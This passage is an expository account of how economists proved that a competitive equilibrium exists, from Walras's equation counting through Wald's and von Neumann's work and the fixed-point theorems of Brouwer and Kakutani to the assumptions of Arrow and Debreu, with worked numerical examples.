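# The existence of competitive equilibrium, from Walras to Arrow and Debreu, and its use in aggregating beliefs

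## What a competitive equilibrium is, and what it means to prove that one exists

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every person and firm, taking the prices as fixed, can carry out the best option those prices allow. At these prices, demand for a good never exceeds its supply, and any good left in surplus has a price of zero. The idea is central to general equilibrium theory, the branch of economics that studies all markets at once. It goes back to the French economist Léon Walras, who in 1874 wrote down the equations that such prices must satisfy but could not show that the equations have a solution. General proofs came in 1954, one by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu and another by Lionel McKenzie.

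The theory later gained a second use, in which a market is one way to combine many people's beliefs into a single set of numbers. The list of goods can include claims that pay out if some event happens, and the equilibrium prices of these claims look much like probabilities. Both applications use the same few definitions.

### Goods, budgets and prices

The economy has a finite list of goods, numbered 1 to n, which includes services and labour. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) treats the same commodity at two places or on two dates as two commodities, so wheat in Chicago in May and wheat in Chicago in June are different goods. A bundle x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists a quantity of each good, and a price list p = (p₁, …, pₙ) gives the price per unit of each. The bundle costs p · x = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ.

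The simplest case is an exchange economy, in which nobody produces anything. Each consumer starts with an endowment e, the bundle she owns before trade, and her income is its value at the going prices, p · e. Her budget contains every bundle x with p · x ≤ p · e, and her demand is the bundle in the budget that she likes best. Where there are firms, each chooses the production plan that earns the most profit, and the profit goes to the firm's owners as further income. "Competitive" means that consumers and firms all treat prices as independent of their own choices. This assumption is roughly accurate for a wheat farmer, but less accurate for an airline that is the only one flying a route.

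Only relative prices matter. If every price doubles, the cost of each bundle doubles and so does the consumer's income, and the inequality p · x ≤ p · e picks out exactly the same bundles as before. She therefore demands the same bundle. Firms rank their production plans in the same order too, since every profit has doubled. The argument works for any positive multiple, so the theory can never determine the overall level of prices, and an economist may fix that level in whatever way is convenient. One way is to set the price of a chosen good at 1. Arrow and Debreu instead scale the prices so that they sum to 1, which confines them to the price simplex:

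Δ = {p : pⱼ ≥ 0 for every good j, and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1}.

With two goods the price simplex is a line segment, with three it is a triangle, and at each corner only one good has a positive price. Prices can also be scaled to lie on a sphere, as Debreu (1975) does for some purposes in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, but he returns to the simplex to prove existence. The simplex has the properties the proof needs, because it is bounded, includes its edges, and contains the straight line between any two of its points.

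### Excess demand and Walras's law

Excess demand is total demand minus total supply, good by good. In an exchange economy with consumers i = 1, …, m,

z(p) = (x₁(p) − e₁) + … + (xₘ(p) − eₘ),

where xᵢ(p) is now consumer i's whole bundle. If the entry for apples is positive, people want more apples at prices p than exist.

These entries cannot vary freely, because Walras's law states that p · z(p) = 0 at any prices, equilibrium prices or not. The proof in *General Equilibrium Theory* (Tamuz, 2021) assumes only that no consumer is ever fully satisfied, meaning that close to any bundle is another she likes better. Suppose such a consumer chose a bundle and had money left over. She could then afford a slightly different bundle that she likes better, so her choice was not her best one. Hence she spends her whole income, p · xᵢ = p · eᵢ, and adding this up over all consumers gives the law. Adding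 firms changes the argument little, because their profits become somebody's income. If consumers can be satiated, we can conclude only that p · z(p) ≤ 0.

One consequence is that if every market but one clears, the last also clears, provided its good has a positive price. All the other terms of p · z(p) are zero, so the last term, which is that good's price times its excess demand, must be zero too. With n goods there are therefore only n − 1 independent equations, the same as the number of relative prices.

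The definition of equilibrium can now be exact. A competitive equilibrium consists of a price list p* in Δ, a best affordable bundle for every consumer and, where there are firms, a most profitable plan for each, such that the resulting excess demand z* satisfies

z* ≤ 0 and p* · z* = 0.

The first condition rules out excess demand for any good. The second adds that a good in surplus has price zero, since otherwise the sum would be negative. The conditions don't require supply to equal demand in every market because, as Arrow and Debreu explain, a surplus pushes a price down but no price can fall below zero. If supply still exceeds demand at a price of zero, the good is free and some of it goes unused.

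### Apples and bread

Suppose an economy has two goods, apples and bread, and two consumers. Consumer 1 owns one unit of apples and always spends two thirds of her income on apples and the rest on bread. Consumer 2 owns one unit of bread and always spends half his income on each good. (A consumer chooses fixed shares like these if she ranks bundles by a weighted sum of logarithms, which for consumer 1 is ⅔ log a + ⅓ log b, where a and b are the units of apples and bread.) The price of bread is 1 and the price of apples is p.

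Consumer 1 has income p. She spends ⅔p on apples at price p, which buys ⅔ of a unit whatever p is, and her remaining ⅓p buys ⅓p units of bread. Consumer 2 has income 1. He buys 1/(2p) units of apples and half a unit of bread. One unit of apples exists, so the apple market clears when

⅔ + 1/(2p) = 1,

which gives p = 1.5. Nobody has to solve the bread market separately. Demand there is ⅓ × 1.5 + ½ = 1, exactly the supply, as Walras's law requires. Consumer 1 ends up with two thirds of the apples, consumer 2 with one third, and they split the bread equally. On the price simplex the same equilibrium reads 0.6 for apples and 0.4 for bread.

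Walras's law also holds at the wrong prices:

| Price of apples (bread = 1) | Excess demand, apples | Excess demand, bread | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/12 | +1/6 | 0 |

In the last row, a twelfth of a unit of apples goes unsold. At an apple price of 2, that surplus is worth as much as the shortage of a sixth of a unit of bread.

### What an existence proof has to show

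The example reduces to one equation in one unknown, which we can solve. An existence theorem can't rely on an explicit solution, because it covers every economy that meets certain stated assumptions, with any number of goods and with unspecified tastes. It asserts that each such economy has at least one equilibrium.

Walras and his successors observed that their system had as many equations as unknowns. Debreu (1983), in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, calls this "an argument that cannot convince a mathematician". Equal numbers of equations and unknowns do not guarantee a solution. For example, no x and y satisfy both x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, and x² = −1 has no real solution. Even when a system has a solution, that solution may include a negative price, which would make it useless here.

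Arrow and Debreu give two reasons for proving that an equilibrium exists. The first is that these equations must be consistent with one another if they are to describe real markets. The second concerns welfare. Under suitable assumptions a competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no reallocation could make one person better off without making someone else worse off, but this result does not apply to an economy that has no equilibrium. A proof of existence does not show how many equilibria there are or whether a market would reach one, and Arrow and Debreu set both questions aside.

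With two goods, continuity is nearly enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. If the price of apples on the simplex is q, bread costs 1 − q, and the excess demand for apples in the example is (1 − q)/(2q) − ⅓. This is very large when q is close to 0 and approaches −⅓ as q approaches 1. Because it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, in this case at q = 0.6. With three goods, the prices range over a triangle, and two excess demands have to be zero at the same point. Each may be zero along a curve, but the argument so far doesn't guarantee that the two curves meet. Economists turned to fixed-point theorems to prove that they do.

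### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

A fixed point of a function f is a point x that f sends to itself, so that f(x) = x. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a set S to itself has a fixed point if S is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in ordinary n-dimensional space, such as a simplex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

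In one dimension, let f be a continuous function from the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, and draw its graph together with the diagonal y = x. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) ≥ 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) ≤ 1. Since the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and any point where it does is a fixed point. A fixed point may not exist if the set is unbounded or not convex. For example, the function f(x) = x + 1 moves every point of the number line, which is unbounded, and a quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which is not convex.

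To use Brouwer's theorem, economists construct a rule that takes in a price list and returns a price list, and that leaves only equilibrium price lists unchanged. If the rule is continuous, the theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

Demand is often not a function of prices. Suppose two consumers each own two apples and one loaf of bread, and both value an apple and a loaf equally. If apples are cheaper, they spend everything on apples, and if bread is cheaper, they spend everything on bread. At equal prices each can afford three items and any three will do, so together they might demand anywhere from zero to six apples. The four apples they own fall within that range, so equal prices are an equilibrium, and the only one. But a function must assign a single quantity to each price. If it assigns six or zero apples to equal prices, no price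 will appear to clear the market, even though an equilibrium exists.

Arrow and Debreu note that demand is single-valued at all prices and incomes only if indifference surfaces, the sets of bundles that a consumer likes equally well, contain no straight segments. One could assume this for consumers. Debreu points out that the problem is harder to avoid for firms, because a firm with constant returns to scale (double the inputs, double the output) that breaks even at one size breaks even at every size, so prices do not determine how much it makes.

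So the theory replaces functions with correspondences, which assign to each point a set of points. A fixed point of a correspondence φ is a point x that belongs to its own set, x ∈ φ(x). *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) gives conditions under which one exists. Let S be as before, let φ assign to each x in S a non-empty, closed, convex subset of S, and suppose that φ has a closed graph, meaning that if xₖ → x, yₖ → y and each yₖ ∈ φ(xₖ), then y ∈ φ(x). Then φ has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which every set φ(x) has one member.

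In the square, a function that equals ¾ up to x = ½ and ¼ after that jumps across the diagonal, so it has no fixed point. Kakutani's conditions require the set at x = ½ to be the whole interval from ¼ to ¾. This adds a vertical bar to the graph, which joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at ½, giving a fixed point there. If the set at ½ contained only the two end points, it would not be convex and there would be no fixed point.

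The same thing can happen to a market. Suppose the two consumers above dislike mixing, so that each cares only about whichever item she has more of. At equal prices, each wants either three apples or three loaves. Their joint demand for apples is then zero, three or six, but there are four apples. At any other prices, both want only the cheaper good, so no prices give an equilibrium.

Kakutani derives his theorem from Brouwer's. He divides the simplex into small simplices, picks a point of φ(x) at each corner x, and interpolates linearly between the corners. The result is an ordinary continuous function, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Finer and finer subdivisions give a sequence of fixed points, and a subsequence converges to some x₀. Because φ has a closed graph, x₀ is a weighted average of points in φ(x₀), so it belongs to φ(x₀), which is convex.

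### Probability, utility and risk

When the goods are claims on uncertain events, demand depends on what people believe and on how they feel about risk. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief in an event, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Two people can assign different probabilities to the same election result and both be consistent with the rules of probability. If exactly one of a list of outcomes will occur, a person's probabilities for them are non-negative and sum to 1, so they have the same form as a point in the price simplex.

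Expected utility is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. A person attaches a utility u(w) to each level of wealth w, weights the utility in each outcome s by the probability πₛ she assigns to that outcome, and chooses the option with the largest total π₁u(w₁) + π₂u(w₂) + …. She is risk-averse if an extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is, so that the graph of u bends downwards. If u(w) = log w and a fair coin toss will leave her with $50 or $150, her average wealth is $100, but her expected utility is ½ log 50 + ½ log 150, or about log 86.6, so she would prefer any certain wealth above about $86.60 to the gamble. Someone with u(w) = w cares only about the average and is called risk-neutral.

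A risk-neutral trader who gives an event probability 0.3 will pay up to 30 cents for a claim that pays one dollar if the event happens, so we can interpret a price between 0 and 1 for that claim as a probability. Later sections examine whether this interpretation holds when traders disagree, differ in wealth and dislike risk.

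## From Walras's equations to the first proofs, 1874–1950

Walras's *Éléments d'économie politique pure*, published in two instalments between 1874 and 1877, begins with the exchange of two goods, extends the theory to any number of goods, and then adds production, new capital and money. Maks (2012), in a survey with Jan van Daal of Walras's work, remarks that economists today generally know only the exchange model. The existence problem already arises in that model.

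### Walras's count

In an economy with n goods and m consumers, Walras chose one good as the numéraire, the good in which he quoted all the other prices. Its own price is therefore 1, which leaves n − 1 unknown prices. The quantity of each good that each consumer ends up with is also unknown, which adds mn unknowns. The total is mn + n − 1.

The equations are of three kinds. Each consumer maximises utility, so the extra satisfaction she gets from a little more of each good must be proportional to its price, which gives n − 1 equations per person. Her purchases must cost what her endowment is worth, which gives one more per person. Demand must equal supply for each good, which gives another n. The total is mn + n, one more than the number of unknowns, but by Walras's law one of the market equations follows from the rest, and dropping it leaves as many equations as unknowns.

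Walras assumed that making each unit of a product takes fixed amounts of labour, land and capital services, and he set each product's price equal to its cost. The system grows quickly as goods are added. Maks describes a version without money that has ten consumer goods, three kinds each of land, labour and capital goods, and four raw materials, which together require 88 equations in 88 unknowns.

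Historians disagree about how much Walras thought he had proved by counting equations and unknowns. According to the HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium*, part of an online history of economic thought, he went no further than the count. Maks disputes this, and has the better evidence. Walras drew a diagram in which supply and demand cross three times, explained that the middle crossing is unstable, and discussed cases with one solution, several or none. He can hardly have believed that having as many equations as unknowns guarantees a solution. For more than two goods, though, his only further argument was tâtonnement.

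### Tâtonnement

Walras intended tâtonnement, French for "groping", to show that a market arrives at the prices that solve his equations. It begins with prices called out at random. Some markets usually don't clear at these prices, so nobody trades. Walras then takes the goods one at a time. He changes the price of good B until the market for B clears, holding the other prices fixed, then does the same for good C. The change in C's price usually upsets the market for B again. He continues to the last good anyway, then starts a second round.

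Walras argued that each round of price adjustments brings the prices closer to equilibrium, because a good's own price has a strong direct effect on its excess demand, while the later changes in other prices affect it only indirectly. Some of these indirect effects raise excess demand and others lower it, so they partly cancel.

Suppose three people each own one unit of a different good, A, B or C, and each spends a third of her income on each good. A is the numéraire, and b and c are the prices of B and C. Total income is 1 + b + c, so people demand (1 + b + c)/(3b) units of B, and B's market clears when b = (1 + c)/2. Likewise, C's market clears when c = (1 + b)/2. If the first prices announced are b = 0.5 and c = 2, the rounds go as follows.

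| | Price of B | Price of C | Excess demand, B | Excess demand, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | +1.33 | −0.42 |
| After round 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.17 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 1.125 | 1.063 | −0.06 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1.031 | 1.016 | −0.02 | 0 |

Both prices approach 1, where all three markets clear. Walras had no proof that this happens in general. He assumed that each market, taken singly, has a price that clears it, and that the direct effects outweigh the indirect ones. Maks credits the French economist Maurice Allais with the first existence proof along these lines, in 1943. The proof covers only exchange, and Allais had to assume that a rise in one good's price increases demand for all the others, as it does in the example. A later section discusses what happens without that assumption.

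In Walras's account, buyers bid prices up and sellers undercut one another, much as traders did at the Paris stock exchange. Textbooks often add an auctioneer who announces the prices, but Maks points out that the word "auctioneer" appears nowhere in Walras's writings.

Bridel and Huck (2002), in *Yet another look at Léon Walras's theory of tâtonnement*, trace Walras's explicit ban on trade at non-equilibrium prices to a criticism by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In 1883 Bertrand objected that people in real markets trade before prices settle, and that each trade changes what they own and therefore what they will demand next. In the previous section's example of apples and bread, the equilibrium price of apples is 1.5. Suppose that at a price of 1, consumer 1 sells a third of a unit of apples for a third of a unit of bread, as she would like to. Given the two consumers' new holdings,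 the price that clears the market is now 10/7, about 1.43. Walras answered Bertrand in 1885 and wrote the suspension of trade into his second edition, in 1889. The rule at least ensures that the equations and the market process refer to the same endowments.

### Cassel's system, and why counting fails

The first proofs started from a simpler system, which the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel published in a textbook of 1918 without citing Walras. Cassel separated the products that people buy from the resources, such as labour and land, that they own and sell. He took demand as a given function of prices and, as Arrow (1973), in *General Economic Equilibrium*, observes, hardly mentioned anyone maximising anything. Let there be n products and k resources. Product i has quantity xᵢ and price pᵢ, resource j has price wⱼ and is available in the amount rⱼ, and a unit of product i requires aᵢⱼ units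 of resource j. The equations are:

- xᵢ = Dᵢ(p, w) for each product: output equals demand;
- pᵢ = aᵢ₁w₁ + … + aᵢₖwₖ for each product: price equals cost;
- a₁ⱼx₁ + … + aₙⱼxₙ = rⱼ for each resource: industry uses all of it.

*The Wald System*, on the HET Website, counts 2n + k − 1 independent equations, after removing one by Walras's law, and the same number of unknowns, after fixing the price level.

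Now suppose that a unit of product A needs 1 unit of labour and 1 of land, that a unit of product B needs 1 of labour and 2 of land, and that the economy has 10 units of labour and 25 of land. If industry uses both resources fully, then

A + B = 10 and A + 2B = 25.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives B = 15, so A = −5. This is the only solution to the two equations, and it is impossible because output can't be negative. Even if the whole labour force makes B, the product that needs more land, it can use only 20 of the 25 units of land.

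Prices can come out negative as well. Suppose there are only 12 units of land, and everyone spends half of their income on each product. Using all the land and labour now means producing 8 units of A and 2 of B. For people to spend equal sums on them, B has to cost four times as much as A. But B takes the same labour as A and twice the land, so it can't cost more than twice as much unless the wage or the rent is negative. The equations do have a solution, in which the wage is minus two thirds of the rent.

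Several authors writing in German noticed such failures between 1929 and 1933. The German mathematician Robert Remak used a very simple model to show that the counting argument does not guarantee non-negative prices (Düppe and Weintraub 2015, *Losing Equilibrium*). Hans Neisser noted in 1932 that the solution to Cassel's system can include negative prices or quantities, and that some flexibility in the input requirements might not prevent this.

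In 1933, Heinrich von Stackelberg raised an objection about economies with more resources than products. Without product A, the example has no solution, because using all 10 units of labour requires producing 10 units of B, while using all 25 units of land requires producing 12.5. Stackelberg understood that some land would be left over and become free. But he thought that dropping the land equation would leave too few equations, since B's cost depends on both a wage and a rent. He concluded that economists had to abandon fixed input requirements. Arrow and Debreu identify his mistake, which was to overlook that a new equation setting the rent to zero replaces the lost one. Walras seems to have had the same worry. According to the HET Website, he kept to equations because he feared that inequalities would leave him with fewer equations than unknowns.

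The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had the remedy, though he didn't connect it with existence. Only scarce resources have a price, he argued in 1933, and nobody can know in advance which resources those will be. So each resource equation should allow for an unused remainder, with the condition that either the remainder or the price is zero. The Viennese banker Karl Schlesinger saw that this might answer both Neisser and Stackelberg. In his version the last line of Cassel's system becomes

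a₁ⱼx₁ + … + aₙⱼxₙ ≤ rⱼ, with wⱼ = 0 if some of resource j is left over.

With 25 units of land, some land must be left over, so the rent is zero. A and B then cost the same, since each needs one unit of labour. People who spend half their income on each buy equal amounts, and the 10 workers make 5 units of A and 5 of B. This takes 15 units of land and leaves 10 idle. The outcome depends on how much land there is:

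| Units of land | If industry must use both resources fully | Under Schlesinger's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5 of A, 15 of B | 5 of A, 5 of B; 10 land idle, rent zero |
| 14 | 6 of A, 4 of B; wage equals rent | the same |
| 12 | 8 of A, 2 of B; wage negative | 6 of A, 3 of B; 1 labour idle, wage zero |

Land is free in the first row, labour in the last, and neither in the middle, which supports Zeuthen's remark that the list of free resources is part of the solution. The condition rules out solutions that make no economic sense, but those that remain can still be unattractive. In the last row, one unit of unemployed labour is enough to reduce everyone's wage to zero.

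### Wald's three proofs

Schlesinger conjectured that his condition was all Cassel's system needed, and he knew a mathematician who could try to prove it, Abraham Wald. Wald came from Transylvania and, as a Jewish immigrant, had no prospect of a university post in Vienna. His teacher, the geometer Karl Menger, found him work tutoring Schlesinger and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in mathematics. Wald presented all three of his existence proofs at Menger's fortnightly colloquium.

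The first two concern Cassel's economy with Schlesinger's amendment. Hildenbrand (1998) gives the core of the system as p = f(x) and r = Ax + u. The first equation is an inverse demand function, which makes the prices at which products sell depend on the quantities produced. The second divides the available resources r into the part that production uses, Ax, and the remainder, u. In the proof of 19 March 1934, each price depended only on the quantity of its own product, so the supply of margarine could not affect the price of butter. In a published comment, Menger set the general case as the next task and declared an end to the period in which economists wrote down equations "without concern for the existence or uniqueness of their solutions".

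Wald presented the general case on 6 November 1934. Each price could now depend on every quantity, but he needed a strong assumption about demand, which economists later named the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose consumers buy the bundle D at prices p, and a different bundle D′ at prices p′. If they could have afforded D′ at p, the axiom requires that they cannot afford D at p′:

if p · D ≥ p · D′, then p′ · D > p′ · D′.

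A single consumer with a definite favourite in every budget obeys this rule, because otherwise she would prefer each bundle to the other. Wald imposed it on the market's total demand, where it can fail even if every individual obeys it. Suppose one person owns 6 units of good X and always consumes two of X with one of Y. Another owns 6 units of Y and always consumes one of X with two of Y. At prices of 1 for X and 2 for Y, they demand a total of 5.4 units of X and 6.3 of Y. At prices of 2 for X and 1 for Y, they demand 6.3 of X and 5.4 of Y. Each total costs 18 at the prices at which they choose it, and the other would have cost only 17.1. The group seems to prefer each total to the other because the change in prices makes the first person richer and the second poorer.

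Wald knew that a market may break the rule even if every individual in it obeys, and he gave only a heuristic argument that it probably wouldn't. He also assumed that demand depends on total income and not on how that income is distributed, which excludes cases like the one above. Arrow and Debreu conclude that Wald in effect assumed a single consumer.

Wald used the axiom to show that the equilibrium is unique. At equilibrium prices, the value of output equals the value of all resources, since price equals cost and unused resources have a price of zero. No other output that the same resources could produce is worth more at those prices. So if there were two equilibria with different outputs, consumers in each could have afforded what they bought in the other, which the axiom forbids.

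Neither proof covered an economy in which many people with different tastes and possessions trade with one another. Wald turned to this case next, and in his 1936 summary of his results he stated a theorem for pure exchange. Each consumer maximises her own utility, so the theorem no longer needs a market-wide axiom, but it requires that the extra satisfaction from a good depend only on how much of that good she has and fall steadily as she gets more. Wald also constructed an exchange economy with three consumers that has no equilibrium. The example impressed Morgenstern, who wrote in his diary on 2 November 1935 that diminishing utility was not sufficient, contrary to what Walras had thought.

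Wald presented the proof of the exchange theorem to the colloquium in November or early December 1935, but it never appeared in print. Menger gave priority in the next volume of proceedings to a paper by John von Neumann and announced that Wald's would follow shortly, but there was no further volume. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Wald lost his job and escaped to the United States, where he became a statistician. He died in an air crash in India in 1950. No one has found the manuscript in his papers or Menger's.

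The method of the lost proof was a matter of guesswork until Düppe and Weintraub went through the correspondence and diaries. On 20 December 1935 Morgenstern wrote that, to solve the Walrasian equations, Wald had to use "even the fixed-point theorem in topology". Morgenstern was a beginner in mathematics, so his word alone might not settle the matter. But on 2 June 1936 von Neumann wrote to Menger that he was curious to see "what Wald has done with the fixed-points". Members of the group had also lectured on the theorem in 1928 and 1930, and Wald's published work already contained a related one-dimensional result. Together, these facts are good evidence that Wald used a fixed-point theorem nearly two decades before Arrow, Debreu and McKenzie did. They don't establish which version he used or whether his argument was sound.

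The published proofs had little influence either. Arrow recalls that Wald's reasoning was formidably complex and American economists began to notice it only about ten years later. When Arrow was looking for a thesis topic after the war, he asked Wald about the existence problem. Wald called it "a very, very difficult problem", and Arrow took this as a reason to leave it alone.

### Von Neumann's growing economy

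Von Neumann had presented his paper at Princeton in the winter of 1932, before any of Wald's proofs. It came out in German in 1937 and in English in 1945. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann 1945) describes an economy that makes goods out of one another and may have many more production processes than goods. Counting equations is then "of no avail", because the task is to find which processes people will use at all.

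There are m processes and n goods. Run once, process i uses up aᵢⱼ units of good j and produces bᵢⱼ units of it one period later. The unknowns are the intensity xᵢ at which each process runs, the price yⱼ of each good, the factor α by which the whole economy grows each period, and the interest factor β, which is one plus the interest rate. An equilibrium has to satisfy two sets of conditions:

- For each good j, α(a₁ⱼx₁ + … + aₘⱼxₘ) ≤ b₁ⱼx₁ + … + bₘⱼxₘ, and yⱼ = 0 if the inequality is strict. Output covers the inputs for an economy α times as large, and a good in surplus is free.
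- For each process i, β(aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₙyₙ) ≥ bᵢ₁y₁ + … + bᵢₙyₙ, and xᵢ = 0 if the inequality is strict. No process earns more than the interest on its inputs, and nobody runs one that earns less.

The first line applies Schlesinger's condition, that a good in excess supply has a price of zero, to a growing economy. The second is the corresponding condition for processes, that a process that would run at a loss is not used. Wald's system has no such condition, because in it the price of every product equals its cost.

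Suppose an economy has two processes, one that turns a unit of iron into 4 units of wheat and another that turns a unit of wheat into a unit of iron. If it starts with 1 unit of iron and 2 of wheat and uses all of both, after one period it has 2 units of iron and 4 of wheat. The economy has doubled, so α = 2. If iron costs twice as much as wheat, each process returns double its outlay, so β is also 2. A third process that turns a unit of iron into only 3 units of wheat would return one and a half times its outlay at these prices. This is less than the interest factor, so the process would stay idle.

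The two factors are equal because both are the ratio of the value of output to the value of inputs at equilibrium prices. Goods in surplus have a price of zero, so the value of output is exactly α times the value of inputs. Nobody runs unprofitable processes, so it is also exactly β times the value of inputs. Von Neumann showed that this common factor is the same in every equilibrium, provided that every process uses or produces some of every good.

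Proving that an equilibrium exists is harder, because the right prices and the right intensities depend on each other. Von Neumann scaled both lists to sum to 1, so that the intensities X lie in a simplex S and the prices Y in a simplex T. Let V be the set of pairs (X, Y) in which the prices are right for the intensities, meaning that only the goods that grow most slowly have a positive price. Let W be the set of pairs in which the intensities are right for the prices, meaning that only the processes with the highest return are in use. A pair in both sets is an equilibrium.

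He proved a lemma that guarantees such a pair. Let S and T be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex sets, and let V and W be closed sets of pairs (X, Y) with X in S and Y in T. Suppose that for every X in S the points Y with (X, Y) in V form a non-empty, convex set, and that for every Y in T the points X with (X, Y) in W also form a non-empty, convex set. Then V and W have a point in common.

The proof smooths out jumps so that Brouwer's theorem applies:

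1. For each X, pick one suitable Y, such as the centre of gravity of the points that V pairs with X. This choice may jump as X changes.
2. Replace each choice with a weighted average of the choices at nearby points. The result is a continuous function from S to T. With a small enough neighbourhood, its graph stays within any chosen distance δ of V, because the sets in question are convex.
3. Construct a continuous function from T to S in the same way, with a graph that stays within δ of W.
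4. Apply one function after the other. This takes S continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem some X returns to itself. Together with its Y it forms a pair that lies within δ of both V and W.
5. Let δ shrink to zero. The distance between V and W must be zero, and since both are closed and bounded, they meet.

Von Neumann's model leaves out a great deal about markets. He assumed that labour and natural resources are available without limit, that workers consume only the necessities of life, and that people reinvest all other income. Consumers in the model make no choices, so he avoided the dependence of demand on prices and incomes, which had led Wald to make his strongest assumptions. Arrow still judges that the paper had a deeper long-run effect on the subject than Wald's work, though its topic was further from the original problem. Von Neumann described production as a list of possible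 processes and treated idle processes and zero prices as a normal part of equilibrium. He also introduced a fixed-point theorem that economists could use elsewhere.

### Kakutani and Nash

Shizuo Kakutani put the lemma into a more convenient form in 1941. His theorem, stated in the previous section, replaces von Neumann's two sets of pairs with a single correspondence from a set to itself. Each result follows easily from the other. To derive von Neumann's lemma, we apply Kakutani's theorem to the correspondence that sends each pair (X, Y) to all the pairs (X′, Y′) for which (X′, Y) is in W and (X, Y′) is in V. A fixed point of this correspondence is a pair that belongs to both V and W. Conversely, given a correspondence φ from S to itself, let V be the set of pairs (x, y) with y in φ(x), and let W be the set of pairs (x, x). By the lemma, V and W have a pair (x, x) in common, so x belongs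 to φ(x).

John Nash applied Kakutani's theorem to the theory of games in 1950. Each player in such a game has a finite number of moves and chooses a probability for each one, so her possible choices form a simplex. Her best replies are the choices that give her the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. They form a convex set, because any blend of two best replies is also a best reply. Nash considered the correspondence that takes each list of choices, one per player, to the set of all lists in which every player makes a best reply to the original list. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some list belongs to its own set. Every player in that list is making a best reply to the others, so nobody can gain by changing her choice alone. Game theorists now call such a list a Nash equilibrium.

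Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Whichever sides they choose, the loser would have done better to show the other side. But if each shows heads with probability ½, neither can do better by switching. Every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is then a best reply, so the fixed point depends on a whole interval of equally good choices, as it did in the market for apples and bread when the consumers valued both equally.

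Nash's proof cannot be applied directly to markets, even though people there also do the best they can given what everyone else does. A player in Nash's games has the same options whatever the others do, but a consumer can choose only among the bundles she can afford, which depend on prices. Prices are also not any player's move, because nobody in a competitive market chooses them.

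## The existence theorem of Arrow and Debreu, 1952–1954

Arrow and Debreu adapted Nash's argument to markets by using a wider class of games, in which the moves open to one player can depend on what the others do, and by adding an imaginary player who only chooses prices. Their model includes both consumers and firms, and consumers spend the wages and profits that production generates. Wald's models had no such circular flow of income.

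### Consumers, firms and owners

There are n goods, m consumers and k firms. Firm j can carry out any plan yⱼ in a set Yⱼ, where a plan lists outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones. A bakery that uses 10 sacks of flour and 20 hours of labour to make 400 loaves has the plan (−10, −20, 400). If flour costs $15 a sack, labour $10 an hour and bread $1 a loaf, its profit p · yⱼ is $400 − $150 − $200 = $50. The k firms include those that do not yet exist but would enter the market at suitable prices.

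Consumer i chooses from a set Xᵢ, which contains every bundle she could live on if money were no object. Labour counts as negative consumption, so someone who works three hours and takes home 30 loaves has the bundle (0, −3, 30). At the same prices this bundle costs nothing, because her wages pay for the bread. She has a utility function uᵢ, an endowment eᵢ and a claim to a share θᵢⱼ of the profit of each firm j. Her budget is therefore

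p · xᵢ ≤ p · eᵢ + θᵢ₁(p · y₁) + … + θᵢₖ(p · yₖ).

Let Y be the set of all totals y₁ + … + yₖ that the firms can produce. Arrow and Debreu assume the following.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I.a | Each Yⱼ is closed and convex and contains 0 | A firm can shut down, scale down any plan, or mix two plans |
| I.b | The only y in Y with no negative entry is 0 | There is no output without input |
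| I.c | If y and −y are both in Y, then y = 0 | Firms cannot reverse production and recover the inputs |
| II | Each Xᵢ is closed, convex and bounded below | Nobody can supply unlimited labour |
| III.a | uᵢ is continuous | Nearly identical bundles have nearly equal utility |
| III.b | For each x in Xᵢ, some x′ in Xᵢ has uᵢ(x′) > uᵢ(x) | No consumer is ever fully satisfied |
| III.c | If uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(x′) and 0 < t < 1, then uᵢ(tx + (1 − t)x′) > uᵢ(x′) | Going part of the way towards a better bundle is already an improvement |
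| IV.a | Some x in Xᵢ is smaller than eᵢ in every entry | Each consumer could live on less than she has of every good |
| IV.b | θᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and θ₁ⱼ + … + θₘⱼ = 1 for each firm j | The consumers own all the firms |

Assumption I.a rules out increasing returns to scale but allows constant returns. It also allows decreasing returns, which Arrow and Debreu explain by inputs that a firm owns but can't sell. They justify I.c by arguing that all production needs some labour, which firms cannot produce. Assumption III.c still permits a consumer to value an apple and a loaf equally, so demand need not be single-valued.

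Assumption IV.a requires every consumer to own some of every good other than labour and, since her endowment of labour is normally zero, to be able to do at least a little of every kind of work. Arrow and Debreu call it "clearly unrealistic". The proof needs only that everyone have something to sell at a positive price. The assumption guarantees this because prices sum to 1, so at least one is positive, and everyone can sell some of every good.

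### The two theorems

A competitive equilibrium is a list of bundles x₁*, …, xₘ*, plans y₁*, …, yₖ* and prices p* that meets four conditions:

1. Each yⱼ* earns the highest profit p* · yⱼ in Yⱼ.
2. Each xᵢ* has the highest utility among the bundles in Xᵢ that consumer i can afford.
3. The price list p* lies in the price simplex Δ.
4. Excess demand z*, which is total consumption minus total production and total endowments, satisfies z* ≤ 0 and p* · z* = 0, so a good in surplus is free.

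Theorem I states that every economy satisfying Assumptions I to IV has a competitive equilibrium.

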